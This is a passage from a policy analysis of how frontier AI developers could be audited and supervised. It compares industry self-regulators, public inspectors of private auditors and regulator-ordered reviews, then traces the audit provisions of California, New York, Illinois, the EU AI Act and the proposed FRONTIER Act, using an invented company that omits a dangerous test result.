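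A government could instead check auditors' work directly by having a second auditor repeat part of an audit with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as one way for an "auditor of auditors" to measure quality. The government would not have to wait for a disaster to learn whether audits were good, but it would have to pay for some of the work twice and persuade or compel developers to give another team access.

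### Dividing power over AI

Private auditing would also prevent any one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. Governments will write the rules, enforce them and make decisions about national security. Brundage and colleagues would give most of the auditing to organisations that have different incentives and fail in different ways. Unlike the claims about expertise and speed, this argument would still apply if government examiners were excellent.

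Ball worries about pressure from outside the AI industry as well as from within it. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies may want to restrict AI products that compete with them, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for limits disguised as technical decisions. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle these conflicts openly, so his licensing commission would have no broad power to make rules and would focus on preventing physical harm and loss of property.

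Licensing would still leave the government with considerable leverage. Officials who wanted to punish a developer could threaten its auditor's licence, and under Ball's scheme revoking that licence would strip the developer of its legal protection. Hadfield and Clark also foresee that, after a major accident, legislators might start dictating details they had left to private regulators. To make political control harder, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing auditors should have several sources of funding and let several governments appoint and remove its board members.

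Dividing power can also make it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure. After an accident, the developer could point to its favourable audit, the auditor could blame its limited access, and the licensing body could say that it had never inspected the developer. A government that employed its own examiners would find it harder to shift the blame.

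## Designs between the two

Several designs divide the work between private bodies and the state. American officials and AI companies have paid most attention to a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI, which the industry would fund and a government agency would supervise. Under another proposal, developers would hire their own auditors and a public inspector would check the auditors' work. British financial regulators sometimes order a firm to undergo a review by a private expert, and the regulators decide what the review covers.

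| Question | Supervised SRO | Private auditors with a public inspector | Expert review ordered by the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The SRO assigns its own staff | The developer picks the auditor; the inspector picks which audits to check | The regulator appoints the expert or approves the developer's choice |
| Who pays? | The industry, through compulsory charges | The developer pays the auditor; a levy can pay for the inspector | The developer |
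| Who sets the scope? | The SRO, under rules the agency has approved | The statute and the contract | The regulator |
| What may the reviewer see? | Whatever the rules oblige members to open | The auditor sees what the law or contract allows; the inspector sees the auditor's files | Whatever the expert reasonably needs for the task |
| Who receives the findings? | The SRO and, if it asks, the agency | The developer and often the state; the inspector reports on the auditor | The regulator, usually with a copy for the developer |
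| Who can act on them? | The SRO, subject to appeal, and the agency | The inspector can punish the auditor but not the developer | The regulator |

### How FINRA works

The SRO proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA (2026) lists its tasks as writing rules, examining firms, enforcing its own rules and federal securities law, and registering and training brokers. Its staff do much the same work as government examiners but are not government employees.

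Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that firms have to join an SRO and that its supervising agency can direct or veto what it does. For FINRA, that agency is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's rules bind its members with the force of law, so it has to file changes with the SEC first. On 22 January, for example, FINRA proposed changes to its rules on underwriting and private placements of securities, and the SEC issued a notice of the proposal five days later (*Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend FINRA Rules*, 2026). The SEC can also add or delete FINRA rules itself, though it rarely does. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

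According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), its board has 22 to 25 members. Ten seats are for the industry, one is for the chief executive, and the rest are for public governors, who therefore outnumber the industry governors.

### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at technology startups and in the White House budget office, first proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google followed in June with a white paper that called its version a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan in an essay. A board of independent technical experts would review frontier models, and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Government agencies and national laboratories would help develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations,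 developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of releasing them in the United States.

This plan focuses on testing models rather than examining how a company manages risk. Thomas also complains that none of the proposals explained who would check compliance, or what would happen when a developer disputed a finding. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX praised Hassabis, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Their support would make the plan easier to enact, though it might worry people who fear that the industry would control its own regulator.

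Bloomberg also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Developers wanted something more predictable than the government's recent interventions. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The plan would have given both industries a larger role in setting safety standards, but it was unclear what the regulator would assess, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. In mid-July, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it.

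By early December 2026 the plan had not produced a regulator. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials had circulated a draft order calling for an SRO. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September is much looser. It creates no organisation that could write binding rules or punish a company for breaking them, though Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation.

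Trump said the same day that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he did not say who might sit on it. In October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Bessent, the plan's best-known sponsor, as a member, so he still has a formal role in AI policy.

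### A detailed design for an AI self-regulator

Thomas's design specifies much of what the other proposals leave out. Any company with a model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations would have to join. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because established developers might otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

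Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. It has more experience with SROs than any other agency, but it lacks the expertise to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors, so no company would be guaranteed a seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove its members. Thomas values this because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

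The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, which would take effect only after both the board and the supervisor approved them. If the SRO neglected a subject, the supervisor could set a deadline for a proposal and write its own rule if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the SRO working, since developers would rather draft the rules themselves.

Separate examination staff would audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only inside a company would also have to pass safety tests. Suppose the examiners found that the invented company had omitted the virus test with a score of 83 from its summary for managers. They would first try to agree with the company on a remedy, such as extra testing. If the company still disputed the finding, it would get a formal hearing and could appeal to the board, then the supervisor and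 finally a federal court. In a serious case, the supervisor could itself suspend a released model or impose a large fine.

This design keeps much of what state supervision offers, including permanent staff who can examine a developer in depth and a regulator that can give orders. But the public would have less control over the examiners, who would answer to a board partly elected by the industry. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same advantages by letting it charge the industry, change rules quickly and pay engineers his benchmark of $1 million a year. He argues that Congress has never given a regulator all these freedoms, but has repeatedly given them to SROs. His case therefore depends heavily on American politics, and would be weaker in a country whose government could pay such salaries itself.

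### Could the industry capture it?

An SRO gives the companies it regulates a formal share in running it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding of an SRO to securities issuers paying the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. It also warns of "composition drift", in which public governors develop conflicts of interest that pull the board away from the public's priorities. Giving public governors a majority of seats would not prevent this.

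FINRA's history gives some support to these worries. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that firms trading there had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC's order required substantial representation from outside the industry. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that FINRA asked the SEC in November 2026 to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. FINRA argues that the old conflict ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff and SEC oversight would keep its regulation independent.

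Thomas calls independent governors a primary defence against capture and cites FINRA's current board as an example. If the SEC grants the request, legislators who copied FINRA would lose that defence. To keep it, they would need to write the independent majority into the AI statute, which the SRO could not change without Congress.

Thomas also replies that developers would want the SRO to scrutinise their rivals. Any given rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one member should benefit from its enforcement. The supervisor could also punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules, and charging computing providers rather than developers directly would reduce any one developer's financial leverage. But rivalry may be a weak safeguard in such a small industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas an AI SRO might have fewer than ten. Its members could disagree about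 a particular test and still all prefer lenient rules.

The Council on Foreign Relations would go further and separate the functions that an SRO combines. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Developers would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would evaluate the models. Multiyear agreements would tie the developers' funding to access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that developers could not quietly withdraw either. This would reduce the industry's influence over the standards but give up some of the speed and inside knowledge that Thomas sees as an SRO's main advantage in writing rules.

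### A public inspector for private auditors

The United States already supervises the private firms that audit public companies. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, to inspect these firms. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. By law, the PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Inspectors select particular audits, read the working papers and question the people who did them. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

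Brundage and colleagues support a similar body for AI. The licensing authorities proposed by Hadfield and Clark, and by Ball, would do part of the same job.

At the invented company, an inspector might find that the auditors had accepted the summary with a score of 78 and never asked for the test logs. The inspector could penalise them, which would give every auditor a reason to ask for logs next time. But the auditors' files would not contain the missing run, so the inspector would have to get the logs from the developer to discover it. Repeating part of the audit, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, would reveal more than reading the auditors' papers. Some other authority would still have to make the developer fix the problem, and by then the company might have released the model.

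This design keeps the private sector's experts and variety of methods, and gives auditors something to fear besides losing a client. They still have reason to fear losing the client, because the developer can replace them. Inspection also does not guarantee sound audits. PCAOB inspectors regularly find serious deficiencies in the financial audits they select.

The cost of two layers is also harder to justify with so few developers. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal law would have private auditors check large developers every year and CAISI test models before release, without the power to block them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this network of private assessors does not yet exist. She suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent. An inspectorate for AI auditors would strengthen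 her point, because a government with enough experts to judge the auditors might need few more to examine the developers itself.

Khan also suggests a cheaper public check, in which a regulator could receive a developer's full report in confidence and see whether the published version left out anything important. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would decide what to redact from their published reports, and the annual audit would not test those decisions.

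### Reviews that the regulator orders

Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets regulators require a report on a financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy firm, law firm or consultancy. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, might order one if it suspects a bank's checks for money laundering are weak. The regulator decides what the review will cover. It can appoint the reviewer itself or have the firm hire one it has approved, and the firm pays either way. The regulator receives the report, which normally stays confidential. Anyone who provides services to the firm in connection with the matter must give the reviewer reasonable help.

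The FCA oversees roughly 40,000 firms and typically orders a few dozen of these reviews a year, so most firms never undergo one. An AI regulator overseeing five to ten frontier developers could order a review of each one every year.

A review of the Royal Bank of Scotland shows that the method can uncover problems that the regulator lacks the authority to fully act on. In 2014 the FCA had the consultancy Promontory investigate how the bank had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory reported in 2016 that inappropriate treatment had been widespread. The FCA published only a summary, but a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. Later that year the FCA said that it could not discipline the bank's senior managers because its powers did not cover most of this lending.

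In the invented company's case, a regulator that heard about the missing virus test from a whistleblower could send in a biosecurity specialist and write the questions itself. The company would pay, as it does for an ordinary audit, but it could not narrow the review or insist on a lenient reviewer. The company might still influence a consultancy that wanted other work from it. The regulator would get expert help without employing specialists permanently, but it would give up the close knowledge of the company that a dedicated team builds over several years. It would also need enough staff of its own to notice problems and understand the specialist's findings.

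This approach is therefore easier to use alongside state supervision than instead of it. The EU has adopted a version of it for AI in Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf.

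## What California, New York and Illinois chose

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois considered both creating a public overseer for frontier developers and requiring a private audit. California enacted neither, New York created a small public office, and Illinois chose the audit.

### California's vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. As introduced, the bill would have created a public body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the development of powerful models. The division would mainly have issued guidance and reviewed the compliance certificates that developers submitted each year, unlike bank examiners, who inspect banks directly.

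That summer an Assembly committee placed the division under a new Board of Frontier Models. The committee also proposed third-party audits starting in 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In August, legislators removed the division and kept the board. Under the bill that reached the governor, developers would therefore hire private auditors every year, and a public board would approve the state's rules for those audits.

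Those auditors would have had a harder task than any later state law has set. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of a later bill. An auditor could hardly have confirmed that a company had obeyed this ban without making an adequacy assessment.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He accepted that the risks were real but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in a dangerous setting. The veto also blocked the proposed board and audit, although his objection did not concern either.

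### SB 53 and the audit it lost

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. An earlier draft would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether large developers were keeping their safety promises. According to the Assembly's analysis, the delay was meant to give the auditing profession time to grow.

Legislators deleted the audit requirement near the end of the session. The Assembly's amendments of 5 September 2025 turned the bill into the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the California Legislature's digest of the new version lists frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports but no audit. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported the deletion the following week.

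The reason for dropping the audit requirement is harder to establish. Developers would not have had to pay for an audit for more than four years, so the immediate burden does not explain the decision well. More probably, SB 53's supporters wanted to avoid a second veto and gave up the provisions that resembled SB 1047. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also lacks the earlier bill's safety procedures before training, its shutdown requirement and its penalties based on computing costs. But this explanation is inferred from which provisions were dropped, rather than from anything the sponsors said.

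Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law.

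Transformer observed that without the audit, enforcement depended on whistleblowers and on what the attorney general's office could piece together from incident reports. The invented company left the virus test score of 83 out of its summary for managers, but no one was hurt and no model weights were stolen, so the omission would not count as a critical safety incident. California would probably learn of it only if an employee came forward.

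### What happened to New York's audit

The successive versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act show that it has no equivalent of the Illinois audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds. Two other accounts say that the Act does require audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists auditing safety protocols among developers' duties, and Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

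| | As introduced, 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Officials' access to the developer's safety protocol or framework | The attorney general could see an unredacted copy | Two state offices could see a copy with only the redactions that federal law required | No right to an unredacted copy |
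| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 5 per cent of the cost of computing used in training | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | 15 per cent of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

New York's original bill would have required annual audits, starting when the law took effect or 90 days after a developer first qualified as large. The 90-day provision may be the source of the mistaken claim that the bill required only a single audit. As in SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with duties that included the ban on unreasonable risk, and so would have had to judge adequacy.

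The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that both chambers passed had no audit clause, but it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Officials with the necessary expertise could have used those records and their access to the safety protocols to check some of a company's claims themselves.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced nearly all of its provisions with ones modelled on California's. They removed the ban, the detailed test records and the officials' access to safety protocols.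 Legislators had already dropped the audit requirement before the bill reached Hochul, so her agreement with them does not explain its absence.

The RAISE Act now requires developers only to describe their use of outside reviewers, not to hire any. A developer's framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the report that accompanies each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none would have to disclose this.

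### New York's office for frontier AI

Hochul's amendments also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to administer the law. It sits within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office and report critical safety incidents to it within 72 hours. They must also send it a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report on frontier model safety. The developers will pay the office's costs.

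The law, as printed in New York State Senate (2026), does not give the office the power to inspect developers, interview their staff or demand their internal records, even though the department already employs bank examiners and seems suited to the kind of supervision Wills proposes. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or for leaving false information in its registration. If a developer breaks its own framework, enforcement requires a lawsuit by the attorney general.

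The office could become more important through its power to write rules. It can require developers to report or publish additional information if this would promote safety and transparency. For example, it might make every developer report all runs of its tests for dangerous capabilities, including runs the developer considers faulty. The invented company would then have to disclose the score of 83 or break the law. But officials who only read reports would still have no routine way to discover that a run was missing.

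In September 2026 Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened in November, ahead of the law's effective date of 1 January 2027. The office does not appear to have proposed any further rules yet. Hochul has said the state could look into requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch".

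New York is setting up other bodies alongside the office. On 10 November Hochul launched a centre that will test frontier models independently, using experts from institutions across the state (PYMNTS, *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline*, 2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state will therefore have people to test models, read reports and bring lawsuits, but nobody whose regular job is to examine how a developer makes its decisions.

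Placing the office in a financial regulator may have a practical advantage. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the office could pass confidential AI safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

### The audit that Illinois adopted

Illinois took most of its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, from the California and New York laws. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the audit as the prominent exception.

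The Illinois audit clause closely resembles the one New York abandoned. Both require the developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Both also require the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible, and require the lead auditor's signature.

The Illinois audit requirement uses almost the same words as New York's original one but produces a different audit. In each case the auditor checks compliance with one section of the law. New York's original section banned models that created an unreasonable risk. The Illinois section has no such ban and requires developers to write, publish and follow a framework, so the review is only a compliance audit.

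The auditor still has to check more than compliance with the framework. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, requires developers to summarise their test results when they release a model, and allows redactions only for certain reasons. If the invented company published the score of 78 and left out the 83, the auditor could report that the public summary was misleading. The auditor could also object if the company redacted something merely because it was embarrassing.

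The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay gives the AI safety community time to build the necessary expertise. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

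### Choosing the auditor and opening the files

Illinois requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to choose and pay their own auditor, but the state will not license auditors or approve a company's choice. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Auditors have not yet agreed on standards for frontier AI, so the first few audits may largely establish them.

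Under the Illinois Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so while owning shares would clearly count, it is less clear whether other consulting work would. The Act does not limit how many years a firm may audit the same developer. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, which lets readers judge some of these relationships.

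The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. To protect its secrets or public safety, it can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The Act guarantees access to materials but does not mention interviews. An auditor at the invented company could ask for the test logs and find the missing run, but the company might refuse to let the auditor question the engineer who ran the test.

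An auditor who finds a serious deviation can describe it and recommend improvements, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. A developer that cared only about money might therefore prefer to pay the first fine, though most will probably worry more about the publicity.

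### Who receives which version of the report

Only the developer is sure to have the full audit report. It must keep an unredacted copy while the model is in use and for five years afterwards. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, which administers the Act.

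These officials may ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer keep its redactions even then, so they have no clear right to see the complete findings. The Act does exempt unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that officials hold from public records requests, which suggests its drafters thought officials might sometimes get them. A developer could share them voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain them in a lawsuit.

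New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the unredacted audit report on request. In Illinois, a company could redact the passage that would have prompted an investigation. The auditor will have finished by then, and the redactions might not be checked until the following year, possibly by a different auditor.

### Proposals for stronger audits

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced two bills in May 2026 that would address several of these weaknesses. The first, on third-party verification, would require large developers to hire a private verifier every year (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would check whether the company had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings. It would also point out where the framework was too vague to check. The verifier, rather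 than the developer, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report.

Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them. After that, they would have to use one accredited by DIGIT, which could revoke the accreditation and stop a verifier's employees from moving straight to a frontier developer. New York's verifiers would then closely resemble the IVOs that Fathom and others have proposed.

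Gounardes's second bill, also before the New York State Senate (2026), would have the office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. That would stop developers from making their audits easier by writing undemanding frameworks, but the office would need enough technical staff to write the standards and review them every year.

In Massachusetts, a Senate provision on frontier AI was still in conference, where negotiators from the two chambers settle their differences, in December 2026.

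Congress may also override state laws. Illinois has partly prepared for a federal system by letting developers comply with equivalent federal requirements instead of its own. Its emergency management agency can accept federal requirements as a substitute only if they also include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. New York's similar provision covers only safety incident reporting.

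### The reasons people gave

The Illinois audit divided the technology industry. In May 2026 Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This would be a powerful objection to an adequacy assessment, but it has less force against a compliance audit, which checks facts such as whether a test result was signed. Even so, frameworks often promise "appropriate" safeguards or "timely" reviews, and an auditor has to decide what those words require.

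OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Dougherty reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI still thought the federal government was better placed to lead on frontier safety, but that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction. Legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Large developers are unlikely to withdraw from Illinois to avoid an audit, and anyone in the country will be able to read the published reports.

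Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared it to the safeguards governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, called it a huge step forward but wanted outsiders to eventually judge whether models were ready for release.

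New York's legislators gave a more modest reason for their final version, which made disclosure compulsory. They found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. In California, Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states without a comprehensive federal law in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

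| Measure | Who would check the developer | What the state can do | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | An annual private auditor, under rules approved by a public board | The attorney general could have sued | Its supporters wanted to prevent catastrophic harm; Newsom objected to regulating models by size and cost |
| California SB 53, signed 2025 | No regular outside reviewer | Receive risk summaries and incident reports; sue | Newsom wanted a balanced model for other states; critics feared unduly burdensome requirements |
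| New York RAISE Act, signed 2025 and amended 2026 | No outside auditor; a state office reads developers' reports | Require more reporting; sue | Legislators wanted consistent disclosure; Hochul wanted more specific duties |
| Illinois SB 315, signed 2026 | An annual private auditor whom the developer chooses and pays | Receive a redacted audit report; sue | Didech wanted safeguards that people could trust; OpenAI favoured matching state laws; TechNet objected to audits without national standards |

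## What the EU, Congress and the White House chose

The European Union has given its own officials the power to investigate frontier developers. The leading bill in the US Congress would have private reviewers do most of the examining and let a cabinet secretary suspend a dangerous model. The White House has so far relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily with government testers and outside auditors.

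### The powers of the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of general-purpose AI models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

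The AI Office can demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for the source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an evaluation by sending the Office a formal alert. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint outside experts, including members of this panel. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers.

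If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also have a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses, or that gives officials incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

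Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market by the first date have until August 2027 to comply. In early December 2026 the enforcement powers were four months old, too new to judge by results. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The proposal kept the powers over general-purpose models and would have extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

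The AI Office has several of the powers that Wills wants supervisors to have, but the Act does not require it to use them continually or to have a dedicated team follow each developer through the year. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not expressly give officials the right to inspect a company's offices or compel its staff to talk. If the invented company left the virus test score of 83 out of its summary, the AI Office could demand the test logs and find the missing run, but it might still have to rely on the head of safety's claim that a technical fault had spoiled it.

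### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter covers much of what the American laws require in a frontier AI framework. Companies must define their risk tiers in advance by measurable capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises this requirement because it leaves companies less discretion around the time of release. They must also send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The public gets only summaries, and only where publishing them would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

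The Code adds private testing to this public oversight. Before releasing a model, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, for further research.

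The developer chooses its pre-release evaluators, who test the model rather than examine how the company makes decisions. Evaluators at the invented company might discover that its model can coach a novice through laboratory work, but they would have no particular reason to read the release committee's minutes, which the AI Office could request. Officials could best combine the two kinds of scrutiny by using the evaluators' results to decide which companies to investigate.

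### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. This official would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks and review them every year. The bill would sort developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months and apply a different review to each tier.

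| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers need one? | "Large" ones, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | "Very large" ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Who does it? | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An IVO licensed by the Under Secretary |
| What must the reviewer judge? | Whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards make the models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk |
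| How often? | Every year | Continually, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report first? | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time |

A very large developer would need both reviews. Counting spending as well as revenue covers young companies that have raised billions of dollars but sell little. However, a developer must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would escape both reviews. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

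The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois one, but improves on it by giving the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents. The auditor could therefore question the engineer who ran the missing virus test. The penalties are also much heavier, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that skipped its audit for a month could owe about $30 million.

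The bill is less clear about how much of the audit report officials would see. The audit provisions entitle them only to a redacted copy, but another clause requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. The bill's sponsors would need to reconcile the two. By contrast, the bill explicitly lets the Under Secretary and the attorney general read the IVO's unredacted assessment report and the evidence behind it.

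### What an IVO could do about a weak framework

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan setting out its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would follow up on the problems it found. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

If the invented company were very large, its IVO would examine the virus test that measures only recall and report it as a weakness. The government and the company would receive the finding on the same day. The company would have 14 days to give the IVO its plan for responding, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary including the IVO's opinion.

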